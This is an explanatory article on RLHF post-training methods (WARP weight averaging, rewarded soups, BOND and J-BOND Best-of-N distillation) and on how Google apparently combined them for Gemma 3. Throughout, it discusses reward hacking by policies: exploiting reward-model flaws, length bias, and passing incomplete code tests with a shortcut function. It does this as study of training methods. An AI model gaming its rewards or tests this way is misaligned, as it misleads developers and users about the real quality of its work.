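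Each round improved the curve, though the gains were smaller after the first few. To check whether the policies had really improved, the team compared their answers with those of three Mistral models. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better than the other model's, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better. Worse answers got the matching negative scores, and ties got 0.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
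|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, original release | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B, version 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE with an EMA anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

This is better evidence than the reward curves because the score comes from comparing answers, not from the reward model used in training. The paper cites a study of language models as judges for this comparison, which suggests that a model judged the answers.

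The improvement is modest. In comparisons with Mistral 7B v2, three rounds of WARP scored 0.10 higher than REINFORCE with an EMA anchor, equivalent to one answer in five moving up a single step, such as from a tie to slightly better. Most of the gain came in the first round.

The scores stopped improving after the third round, while the reward curves kept rising slightly. One would expect this gap when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, but it could also mean that the judge no longer detected small improvements. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to interpret without margins of error, which the table doesn't include.

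The team also ran the third-round policy on standard tests, with Gemma 1.1 for comparison.

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP scored higher than Gemma 1.1 on every test, with the largest gain, 11.2 points, on school maths, so its policy hadn't lost its general abilities in exchange for a higher reward. But Gemma 1.1 was a separate release, and its reward model, prompts and SFT data may all have differed. To learn how much of the gain came from averaging, we would need scores for the SFT model and for an ordinary REINFORCE run with the same data and reward model.

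### What the extra runs cost

WARP adds no compute when the finished policy is used, but training takes much more. Three rounds with two policies take 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as a single run of 9,000 steps. At 128 responses per step, the policies generate 5.9 million responses instead of 1.2 million. All five rounds take 66,000 steps. The two runs in a round can happen in parallel, but the rounds have to happen one after another.

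Ramé and colleagues call the extra compute "a feature rather than a bug" because WARP offers a way to improve a model by using more compute in post-training. That would be valuable, since extending an ordinary RLHF run can make reward hacking worse. The side-by-side scores suggest WARP keeps improving the model for about three rounds.

The experiments don't show that WARP is the best use of the compute. The comparison with a single EMA run doesn't give both methods the same amount of compute, and a developer could use the extra compute for a larger reward model or for collecting and scoring fresh comparisons. Running two policies and merging them once looks like a better use of compute than the full procedure, because it provides most of the gain in preference with about twice the compute of one run.

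### Is KL a good measure of hacking?

WARP is designed to get more reward at the same KL. This makes sense if a policy with a lower KL is less likely to be hacking the reward. KL gives a useful warning in extreme cases, such as the run without a penalty, but it measures only how much the policy's probabilities have changed, not whether the changes are good or bad.

Suppose the SFT model begins 5% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it do so every time. This harmless change adds log 20, or about 3, to the KL. Now suppose that, when asked about a book that doesn't exist, the SFT model invents a plot half the time and admits ignorance the other half. If training makes it invent a plot every time, this harmful change adds only log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL on that prompt, less than a quarter as much as the harmless one.

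The paper's length measurements show the same problem. Responses grew longer as KL increased, and at the same KL they were longer in the third round than in the first. If longer answers received higher rewards, as they often do, some of the improvement in the curve may have come from length. We can't tell how much without a control reward or a comparison of answers of equal length.

This fits the concern that merging can strengthen a habit the policies share, but doesn't confirm it, because each new round also trains the policies further against the same reward model. That alone could make their answers longer.

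Ramé and colleagues tried to correct the length bias by subtracting 0.0005 from the reward for each token. An extra 320 tokens lowers the reward by 0.16, which equals the gap between the two reward plateaus in the SFT-anchor runs. A policy trained with this penalty wrote much shorter answers. Merging it with a policy trained without the penalty reduced the bias and also improved the curve of reward against KL. The researchers attribute the better curve to the greater difference between the two policies.

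The fix worked because they already knew about the flaw and changed the reward in one of the runs.

### Rewarded soups

A year before WARP, in *Rewarded soups*, Rame and colleagues merged policies trained on different rewards in order to serve people with different preferences without training a new model for each person. They train one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then mix their weights:

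θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where the λs sum to 1

A developer can choose the λs after training. If one policy learned to write complete summaries and another learned to write factual ones, the developer can give the second more weight for a user who cares more about facts.

The standard alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, combines the rewards before training and needs a separate run for every balance between them. Rame and colleagues compared the two approaches on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, using one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. They measured each method's distance from an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, the weight mixtures scored 0.367 and the separately trained policies 0.340. On Reddit posts, the mixtures were slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. Two training runs therefore did nearly as well as a whole series.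 The researchers also averaged four assistant policies, each trained with a different reward model, in another test.

They also prove a result about imperfect rewards. Suppose a user wants some weighted sum of the available rewards, and the mixtures include the best achievable policy for every weighting. Then one of the mixtures is the best policy for that user, even if nobody knew the user's preferences during training. The experiments support the second assumption only approximately.

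For reward hacking, the first condition is harder to meet, because no weighted sum with positive weights removes a bias that every reward model shares. Adding a reward that corrects the others helps, as the length penalty did in WARP. WARP's main experiments used the same reward for every policy, so they had none of this protection.

### Moving anchors in 2026

WARP's EMA anchor soon loses touch with the SFT model, and the policy moves back towards its starting point only at the end of each round. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the SFT model in the penalty throughout training. They penalise the policy for moving away from two references at once, the SFT model and the policy as it was before the current update:

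penalty = β × [α × KL(policy ‖ SFT model) + (1 − α) × KL(policy ‖ current policy)]

In this formula, α is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two. He and colleagues prove that the combined penalty is equivalent to having a single anchor, whose probability for each response is proportional to

P_SFT^α × P_current^(1 − α)

Suppose the SFT model gives a response a probability of 1%, the current policy gives it 81%, and α is 0.5. Averaging the two probabilities would give 41%. The formula gives about 17%, because multiplying probabilities pulls the result closer to the SFT model's low value. A response that is very unlikely under the SFT model therefore stays fairly unlikely under the anchor.

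The method is similar to weight averaging. If a model's logits changed in exact proportion to its weights, averaging the weights of the SFT model and the current policy would combine their token probabilities as this method does. The main difference from WARP is that the SFT model's share never shrinks.

This changes where training can end up. If the update were exact and training continued until the policy stopped changing, the formulas imply that the policy would reach the same solution as ordinary RLHF with an SFT anchor and a penalty strength of α × β. With α = 0.5, the penalty is half as strong as the original, so the policy can move further from the SFT model. There is still a limit on how far it can move, which an EMA anchor alone would not set.

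The researchers tested the combined penalty with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Their version beat standard PPO in 58.5% of comparisons, or 60.4% when it also kept PPO's usual limit on the size of each update. It also got more reward at the same KL, by a margin that grew with KL, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. A language model judged the comparisons, so these win rates have some of the same uncertainty as WARP's side-by-side scores.

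Zhang and Ba keep the EMA anchor but change how they apply the penalty to individual tokens. WARP calculates one penalty for the whole response and subtracts it from the reward. This penalises each token for every later departure from the anchor, even if the token itself was a reasonable choice. Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for the difference from the anchor at its own position.

They tested this on questions that a model with 3 billion parameters had to answer with the help of a search engine.

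| Training method | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| EMA anchor with WARP's penalty on the whole response | 10.6% |
| GRPO, a standard method for training reasoning models | 31.2% |
| GRPO with an EMA anchor and a penalty on each token | 34.8% |

The poor result for WARP's penalty doesn't mean that WARP fails at training chat assistants. The test seems to have included only WARP's anchor and penalty, without merging or LITI, and the model wrote long chains of reasoning, in which blame for later tokens can accumulate. The EMA anchor appears to help, since adding one to GRPO raised accuracy by 3.6 points. But the test questions have known answers, so the policy had much less opportunity to exploit a faulty reward than it would with a learned reward model.

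## BOND: training a model to imitate Best-of-N sampling

WARM and WARP average weights, but the policy still trains on the reward model's raw score. BOND (Best-of-N distillation), which Sessa and colleagues published in July 2024, instead trains the policy to match the quality of Best-of-N sampling in a single attempt. Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### A simple method that is hard to beat

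*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that if people's preferences change, a developer using Best-of-N only has to update the reward model, whereas an RLHF policy needs retraining. The paper also cites a proof that Best-of-N strikes the best possible balance between win rate and KL divergence from the original model. According to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), Best-of-N performs remarkably well even when N is small.

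The drawback of Best-of-N sampling is that the model has to generate extra samples for every answer. With an open model such as Gemma, users would also have to run the large reward model. BOND moves this work into training, so Google does it only once.

### The Best-of-N distribution

Training a model to imitate Best-of-N requires knowing how likely Best-of-N is to return each response. For a given prompt, a response's quantile, q, is the probability that the reward model scores a random response from the anchor no higher. A response with q = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the anchor's responses.

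If no two responses have the same reward, the quantile of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as *InfAlign* (2024) proves. The best of N responses has a quantile of q or less only if all N of them do, and the probability of that is q^N. The slope of this curve gives the factor by which Best-of-N changes the probability of a response at quantile q:

N × q^(N−1)

With N = 4, a response at q = 0.9 becomes 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times as likely, and one at q = 0.5 becomes 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 times as likely.

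| Quantile of the response | Factor with N = 4 | Factor with N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |

Raising N from 4 to 16 barely increases the probability of a response at the 90th percentile of reward, but it nearly eliminates average responses and shifts probability to the top few percent. Under the reward model, a Best-of-4 response scores higher than a single sample 80% of the time, and a Best-of-16 response does so 94% of the time.

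Language models sometimes write the same response twice, so Sessa and colleagues also derive an exact formula that allows for repeats. Suppose the anchor has only two possible answers, a good one it gives 20% of the time and a bad one it gives 80% of the time. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four samples are bad, which happens 41% of the time. It returns the good answer the other 59% of the time, which is 2.95 times as often as the anchor does, rather than 4 times.

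The KL divergence from the anchor is the average logarithm of the factor, taken over the responses that Best-of-N returns. Over those responses, log q averages −1/N, so

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16, so Best-of-N stays close to the anchor. Some policies in the WARP experiments had a KL of 65 or more, and Best-of-N would need about 10^28 samples per prompt to reach 65.

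### Rewarding rank instead of score

The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If r is log q, where q is the response's quantile, and β is 1/(N − 1), this multiplier becomes q^(N−1), which is the Best-of-N factor apart from a constant. Best-of-N is therefore the exact solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with this reward and penalty. β is 1/3 for N = 4 and 1/15 for N = 16, so a larger N means a weaker penalty.

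Because of the logarithm, the policy gains far more by avoiding its worst responses than by turning good responses into excellent ones. A response at the 1st percentile scores −4.6, a median response −0.7, one at the 90th percentile −0.1, and the best possible response 0.

Best-of-N also gives a response little extra probability for an extreme score. Suppose a sensible response at the 90th percentile scores 2, and a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model scores 9. In ordinary RLHF with β = 1, the second response's probability rises about 1,100 times as much as the first one's. The ratio is 1.4 with Best-of-4 and 4.9 with Best-of-16. This protection could matter in practice because reward models tend to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar text, as the *WARM* paper notes.

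Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make the quantile reward more resistant to reward hacking, but they don't test it. The arithmetic supports the conjecture only for errors in the size of a score, because a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first still gets the largest increase.

Suppose the anchor generates such a response once in a thousand attempts. Best-of-4 returns one 0.4% of the time, Best-of-16 1.6% of the time, and Best-of-1,024 64% of the time. The figures would be the same for a response that was rare because it was brilliant, since Best-of-N selects only by the reward model's ranking. Quantiles also do little to correct a general bias towards length. If longer responses always rank higher, Best-of-N picks the longest one, whether the reward model adds a tenth of a point or ten points for the extra length.

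Ranking can strengthen a trivial preference. Suppose every response to "What is the capital of France?" is correct, and the rewards all lie between 2.00 and 2.02. Training on raw rewards would barely change the policy. Quantiles spread the same responses over the whole range from 0 to 1, so training pushes the policy towards the slightly preferred wording as strongly as it would if the responses differed greatly in quality.

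### Combining forward and backward KL

Training can move a policy toward the Best-of-N distribution by reducing either the forward KL or the reverse (also called backward) KL, the same two divergences used in distillation from a teacher. To reduce the forward KL, the training program samples N responses from the anchor and trains the policy to reproduce the best one, as in SFT. To reduce the reverse KL, it samples responses from the policy itself and trains the policy by reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward and the matching KL penalty.

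Forward KL tends to spread a policy too widely, while backward KL can make its responses too alike. Sessa and colleagues therefore combine them in the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) × KL(Best-of-N ‖ policy) + w × KL(policy ‖ Best-of-N)

The paper calls the mixing weight w β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF. Training only imitates selected responses at w = 0 and uses only reinforcement learning at w = 1.

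The researchers compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. The policy was a T5 model that had been through SFT, and the reward came from another T5 model that judges whether a summary follows from the article. With N = 8, only the equal mix (w = 0.5) kept both divergences low. It raised the average log quantile about as much as backward KL alone did, while forward KL alone raised it less. The pattern was the same for N = 4 and N = 16. The paper plots these results but gives no figures for the gaps. In a later test on Gemma 7B with five mixing weights, 0.5 again gave the best balance of reward and KL.

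Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, but they use only the backward KL. They report better results than standard KL-penalised reinforcement learning, so the quantile reward seems useful even without the forward KL.

### Estimating a quantile

A reward model scores a response but doesn't give its quantile. The simplest way to estimate the quantile is to sample several responses to the same prompt from the anchor and calculate the fraction that score no higher. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt on XSum, so their estimate for a median response would typically be off by about 12 percentage points.

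A larger N magnifies such errors because the formula raises the quantile to the power N − 1. If the true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the target probability is 6% too high for N = 2 and more than twice its correct value for N = 16.

The researchers also trained a language model to predict the quantile from the prompt and the response. It needed only one anchor response per prompt during training, because it could apply what it learned from one prompt to similar ones. With N = 8, it worked about as well as counting. However, this approach adds another learned model whose mistakes the policy might exploit.

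### Repeating Best-of-2

Choosing N in advance is hard. A large N takes a lot of compute to sample, is sensitive to errors in the quantiles, and is more likely to lead to reward hacking. With a small N, such as 4, the policy soon matches Best-of-N and has nothing left to learn from the target. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, also argues that a fixed target limits how good the policy can become.

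Sessa and colleagues avoid the problem by repeating a small step. If a model writes Best-of-2 responses, taking the better of two of its responses is equivalent to Best-of-4 from the original model. Iterative BOND trains the policy to imitate Best-of-2 from an anchor model, replaces the anchor with the new policy, and repeats. If each imitation were perfect, ten rounds would give the equivalent of Best-of-1,024 without comparing more than two responses at a time.

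On XSum, the researchers ran iterative BOND with either Best-of-2 or Best-of-4 steps, replacing the anchor every 1,000 training steps. For comparison, they trained policies with fixed targets of N = 4, 8 and 16. Rewards under the fixed targets levelled off, soonest for the smallest N. Both iterative runs kept improving, and the one with Best-of-4 steps improved faster. At the same KL from the starting policy, however, the iterative and fixed versions had essentially the same reward, so the benefit of iteration was that it took less compute to reach a higher KL.

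Repeating Best-of-2 also removes a safeguard. With a fixed N, no response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the original anchor, but with repetition that limit doubles every round. The flawed response that began at one in a thousand would make up 64% of the policy's output after ten rounds if each imitated Best-of-2 perfectly. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop instead of choosing N.

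### J-BOND, step by step

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Faster WIND*, call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" because it uses samples and computation inefficiently. J-BOND, the practical algorithm that Sessa and colleagues propose, needs only three responses per prompt. The J stands for Jeffreys. Each training step works like this:

1. For every prompt in the batch, the policy writes one response and the anchor writes two.
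2. The reward model scores all three.
3. For the forward KL, the training program makes the better of the two anchor responses more likely under the policy.
4. For the backward KL, the policy's response earns −2.77 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for being more likely under the policy than under the anchor.
5. An optional extra KL penalty, with strength γ, holds the policy closer to the anchor.
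6. The program updates the policy and moves the anchor's weights a small part of the way towards the policy's, typically 2%.

Two anchor responses are too few for a useful estimate of the quantile, so J-BOND uses the simple reward in step 4 instead. The value −2.77 is −log 16. A median response has a one in four chance of scoring below both anchor responses, so its average reward is (−log 16)/4 = log 0.5, or about −0.69, which is exactly its log quantile. The average reward is also close to the log quantile at the 10th percentile (−2.25 against −2.30), but much further from it at the 1st (−2.72 against −4.61).

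A policy response that beats both anchor responses earns no more than one that beats only the weaker of them. Sessa and colleagues found no benefit in giving the middle position a separate reward. The backward part therefore gives the policy very little incentive to produce responses with exceptional scores. The policy keeps improving because the forward part always favours the better anchor response, and because the anchor itself improves, so a response that was excellent early in training is ordinary later. If the reward model consistently ranks a flawed kind of response higher, that kind can still become more common through the same process.

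The moving anchor is an EMA, as in WARP. On Gemma 7B, the researchers compared the EMA anchor with one they replaced every 50 steps. Both runs gained reward at the same rate, but the EMA run had a much lower KL. On Gemma 2B, they tried moving the anchor 1%, 5% and 10% of the way at each step, and reward rose faster when the anchor moved faster. They also tried values of γ from 0 to 2. Higher values slowed the policy's movement away from the SFT model and improved the balance between reward and KL.

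### J-BOND against standard RLHF

In their main comparison, Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND and with REINFORCE, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. The REINFORCE baseline included the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and they ran it at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Its results depended heavily on the penalty strength. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL grew steadily, and its reward at a given KL was higher than in any of the four baseline runs.

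As with WARP, these curves show the reward used in training. The researchers later published scores for the finished policies, which are better evidence.

| Test | Standard RLHF | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Answers compared with Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Answers compared with Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Answers compared with Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
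| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

Gemini scored the first three comparisons on the same scale as for WARP. J-BOND leads on every measure, by 8.8 points on school maths but only very slightly in the comparisons of answers. The table shows the best checkpoint for each method and gives no margins of error.

It's also unclear which part of J-BOND accounts for its gains. J-BOND used a moving anchor while the baseline's was fixed, so the two methods differed in more than their rewards. In the WARP experiments, plain REINFORCE with a moving (EMA) anchor scored almost exactly the same as J-BOND against the same three Mistral models. If both papers used similar prompts and the same judge, the moving anchor may explain most of the gain in answer quality, and the quantile reward may add little.

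The researchers also adapted the method of Amini and colleagues to use J-BOND's simple reward and trained it with fixed values of N from 4 to 512. J-BOND again had the better balance of reward and KL, but this doesn't settle the question because the adapted method used only backward KL and lacked the moving anchor. A run with REINFORCE, the raw reward and J-BOND's anchor would be more informative.

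Besides Gemma 1.1, Google used J-BOND to train CodeGemma 1.1, which is for programming, and RecurrentGemma, which has a different architecture.

### When N is too large

The risk of imitating Best-of-N depends on how good its responses are, and a larger N can make them worse. Khalaf and colleagues find that if true quality rises with the reward model's score up to some point and then falls, the average true quality of Best-of-N responses has at most one peak as N grows. A developer can therefore find the best N with a simple search, but only with a control reward or some other trusted judge of quality.

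Best-of-N can choose poorly even when the reward model ranks most responses correctly. In one simulation, the reward model ranked responses correctly except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. Best-of-4 picks a response from that top 5% only 19% of the time, but Best-of-16 does so 56% of the time and Best-of-50 92%. From about N = 50, choosing randomly among the N responses, with better odds for higher scores, achieved roughly 10% more true reward than plain Best-of-N.

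The researchers also trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and for some of the small models a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the runs where reward hacking appeared, true quality rose and then fell as N increased. When a reward model's scores were inversely related to true quality throughout, the original model with no selection performed best.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows mathematically that Best-of-N can multiply the effect of the reward model's errors by at most N, because it makes no response more than N times as likely. If a reward model misranks 1% of pairs of ordinary responses, the true win rate of Best-of-16 could be up to 16 percentage points lower than the reward model indicates. If it misranks 10%, the possible gap reaches 100 points at N = 10, so the bound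 no longer guarantees anything. This is the worst case, in which all the mistakes concern the responses that Best-of-N is most likely to pick.

Sriraman and Block also show that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves close to the highest win rate possible for any method that samples and scores responses. An earlier analysis had found Best-of-N suboptimal for a different goal, raising the average true reward.

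They also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N grows. It samples N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 4, responses in the top quarter become four times as likely, whether N is 40 or 4,000. Someone still has to choose M, and a response wrongly ranked in the top 1/M still benefits, but a larger N no longer increases its advantage.

J-BOND has no such limit. The KL of Best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, so the steady rise in J-BOND's KL corresponds to exponential growth in N. This comparison is approximate because a trained policy doesn't follow the Best-of-N distribution exactly, but it suggests that a long J-BOND run can optimize against the reward model as strongly as Best-of-N with a very large N. Sessa and colleagues describe BOND as complementary to WARM, which might delay reward hacking in such a run.

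### When the model can try more than once

The benefit of Best-of-N sampling depends heavily on how well the judge chooses among the samples. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the MATH benchmark. The model answered about 22% of the problems correctly in a single attempt. With 32 attempts, at least one was correct for 60% of the problems. But when a learned verifier picked one of the 32, its choice was correct only 26.8% of the time, a gain of less than five percentage points over a single attempt.

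More attempts often lowered the accuracy of the verifier's choice, because the extra attempts included more wrong answers that the verifier rated highly. Accuracy fell faster at higher sampling temperatures, which make responses more random. This problem doesn't arise when a program can check the answer. A model that fails 80% of the time on one attempt will fail on all of 16 independent attempts less than 3% of the time, and the checker will find any correct answer among them. Imitating Best-of-N is safest with this kind of verifiable reward, because it ranks correct answers first.

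Chow and colleagues train models to be used with Best-of-N, whereas BOND tries to make Best-of-N unnecessary. These aims can conflict because ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to give the best single answer, which can reduce the variety among its attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reduced the share of problems that the Gemma model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 61.6% to 59.8%. Training the model for repeated attempts raised the share to 67.1%. On MATH, using the verifier during training raised Best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-attempt accuracy from 22% to 26%.

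The researchers didn't include BOND in these comparisons. Its forward KL should preserve some variety, but its target narrows as N grows, and a policy that nearly always produces its highest-ranked response gains little from repeated sampling. That tradeoff is reasonable for a chat assistant, whose users normally read one answer. For programming or mathematics, where a checker can sort through many attempts, the loss of variety may outweigh the benefit of a better first attempt.

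## Gemma 3 and Gemma 4: the combined recipe

Google DeepMind's researchers tested WARM, WARP and BOND in separate experiments, and Google then combined the three methods in Gemma 3's post-training. It released Gemma 3 in March 2025 in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. This was the first Gemma release for which Google has reported averaging reward models. Gemma 4 followed in 2026. Google calls its recipe similar but has published much less about it.

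### What Google discloses about Gemma 3

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the training methods in one sentence and the rewards in two. The team used "an improved version of knowledge distillation" from a large instruction-tuned teacher, a model already trained as an assistant, and reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP.

The rewards were meant to improve helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, and to reduce harmful output. Google names three sources for them:

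- averaged reward models, which learned from human feedback
- the results of running the code that the policy writes
- known answers to maths problems

There may be others, since the team introduces the list with "this includes".

The first item cites WARM and refers to "weight averaged reward models", so Google clearly averaged the weights of reward models. The plural "models" doesn't make clear whether Google averaged several networks into one reward model, as in the WARM experiments, or made several averaged models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

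Ramé, Ferret and Vieillard, who worked on WARM and WARP, are among Gemma 3's first authors, and Sessa, who led BOND, was a contributor. The methods' developers were therefore available to adapt them.

### A likely pipeline

Google has not published a diagram of the training process or described it step by step. The table shows the most plausible reconstruction.

| Step | What Google states | What is inferred |
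|---|---|---|
| 1. Distillation | The model learns from a large instruction-tuned teacher | This comes before reinforcement learning, and the student writes at least some of the responses |
| 2. Reward models | Google trains reward models on human feedback and averages their weights | The networks share a pre-trained model and differ in data order and hyperparameters |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | The policy learns from several kinds of reward, with a method based partly on BOND | It learns to imitate the better of two responses from a slowly moving anchor |
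| 4. Merging | The method is also based on WARP | Google trains several policies, merges them and moves the result partway back to the starting weights |
| 5. Repetition | Nothing | Google repeats steps 3 and 4 |

It is fairly safe to infer that distillation, the first step, comes before reinforcement learning, the third. The team lists distillation first and calls reinforcement learning a "finetuning phase", and Gemma 2 used the same order. The distillation is also likely on-policy, because the team cites Agarwal and colleagues, though it also cites the original work on distillation, which used fixed data.

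MedGemma 1.5 is a medical version of Gemma 3, and its developers used "the same recipes as Gemma 3" for post-training, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). For distillation, they sampled 256 teacher logits per token and trained the student with a cross-entropy loss. The Gemma 3 team describes this method only for pre-training, but probably used it in post-training too. If so, the distillation used forward KL, because minimising cross-entropy with a fixed teacher also minimises forward KL.

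The three reinforcement learning methods are fairly easy to combine. WARM provides a reward, BOND trains a policy on it, and WARP merges policies from separate runs. The WARP experiments used REINFORCE for the individual runs, but J-BOND could replace it, especially since WARP and J-BOND both already use an EMA anchor. This is the simplest way to combine the methods, but Google may have kept only parts of each.

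Google doesn't give the teacher's name or size, but it is probably a Gemini model. Distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, which is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens, and Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer.

The Gemma 3 Technical Report also omits how many reward models or policies Google averaged, how many rounds of merging it ran, and what changed in the "improved versions". The numbers of models and rounds affected the results in the WARM and WARP experiments. The report doesn't give the size of the reward models either, so readers can't tell whether Google kept Gemma 2's very large reward model or replaced it with an average of smaller ones.

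The relative weights of the rewards are also unknown. A learned reward has no natural unit, while a maths checker might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the scores for ordinary conversations range over five points, training on raw rewards could give conversation much more weight than mathematics. BOND reduces this problem because it uses only the ranking of responses to the same prompt. The balance would then depend largely on how many prompts of each kind Google included.

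### Rewards that a program can check

Gemma 3's rewards for code and mathematics are verifiable, meaning a program computes them. The Gemma 3 team cites DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3, earlier models trained with such rewards for mathematics.

WARM has no role in these tasks because there are no learned reward models to average. The checks also avoid some of the weaknesses that WARM was meant to reduce. A program that compares two numbers doesn't give higher scores to long or polite answers, and it doesn't become less accurate as the policy's writing changes during training, as a learned reward model can. Google can therefore train the policy further on maths problems before the reward becomes misleading.

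However, a check can be incomplete. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 4, 9] and [2, 3, 8]. A function that returns the last number passes both tests but fails on [9, 4, 1]. If the policy writes this function, it still gets the full reward. In mathematics, a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a correct one, because the check covers only the final answer.

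Averaging policies would probably help only if the other runs hadn't learned the same shortcut. Adding the list 9, 4, 1 to the tests is a more direct fix.

Verifiable rewards also fit awkwardly with J-BOND as published. J-BOND penalises the policy's response only if it scores below both of the anchor's responses. When answers are simply right or wrong, the penalty requires a wrong answer from the policy and two right answers from the anchor. If the anchor solves a hard problem 20% of the time, J-BOND penalises a wrong answer only 4% of the time. For an easier problem that the anchor solves 80% of the time, it penalises a wrong answer 64% of the time.

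The penalty therefore has the least effect on the problems the policy most needs to learn. The other part of J-BOND trains the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers, but on the hard problem both are wrong 64% of the time. Google's improved version of BOND may address this, perhaps by sampling more answers per problem.

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

The largest Gemma 3 model has the same nominal size as the largest Gemma 2 model, and it scored higher on most tests.

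| Evaluation | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath (another maths test) | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1220 | 1338 |

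The Arena ratings imply that people would prefer Gemma 3 in about 66% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Gemma 3's rating was preliminary, from 8 March 2025. The team also gives a second pair of LiveCodeBench scores, 29.0 and 39.0, without explaining why they differ from the first pair. The gain is about the same in both pairs.

Gemma 3 improved most in mathematics. Its SimpleQA score hardly changed, which makes sense because learning to reason through a problem doesn't supply missing facts. Its IFEval score didn't improve either, although the reward mix was partly meant to improve instruction following. Gemma 2 had already scored above 90 on that test.

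To see how much of the improvement came from post-training, it helps to look at the models before that stage.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B before | Gemma 3 27B before | Gemma 2 27B after | Gemma 3 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.6 | 82.6 | 91.1 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 51.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 87.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

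The clearest case is HumanEval, where Gemma 3 was slightly worse than Gemma 2 before post-training and 36 points better afterwards. On MATH, its lead grew from about 8 points to more than 33. Gemma 3 4B scored 24.2 on MATH before post-training, far below Gemma 2 27B, but 75.6 afterwards, 20 points above the larger model's final score.

The comparison isn't exact. On MATH, for example, the team gave the pre-trained models four worked examples and the post-trained models none. Pre-training may also have prepared Gemma 3 to learn more from post-training in ways these tests don't measure. Even so, the new post-training recipe as a whole probably accounts for most of the gain in mathematics and in writing short programs.

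Post-training lowered some long-context scores. RULER tests whether a model can use information spread through a long input. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the 12B model's score fell from 80.7 to 57.1, and the 27B model's fell from 72.9 to 66.0.

### Why no single method gets the credit

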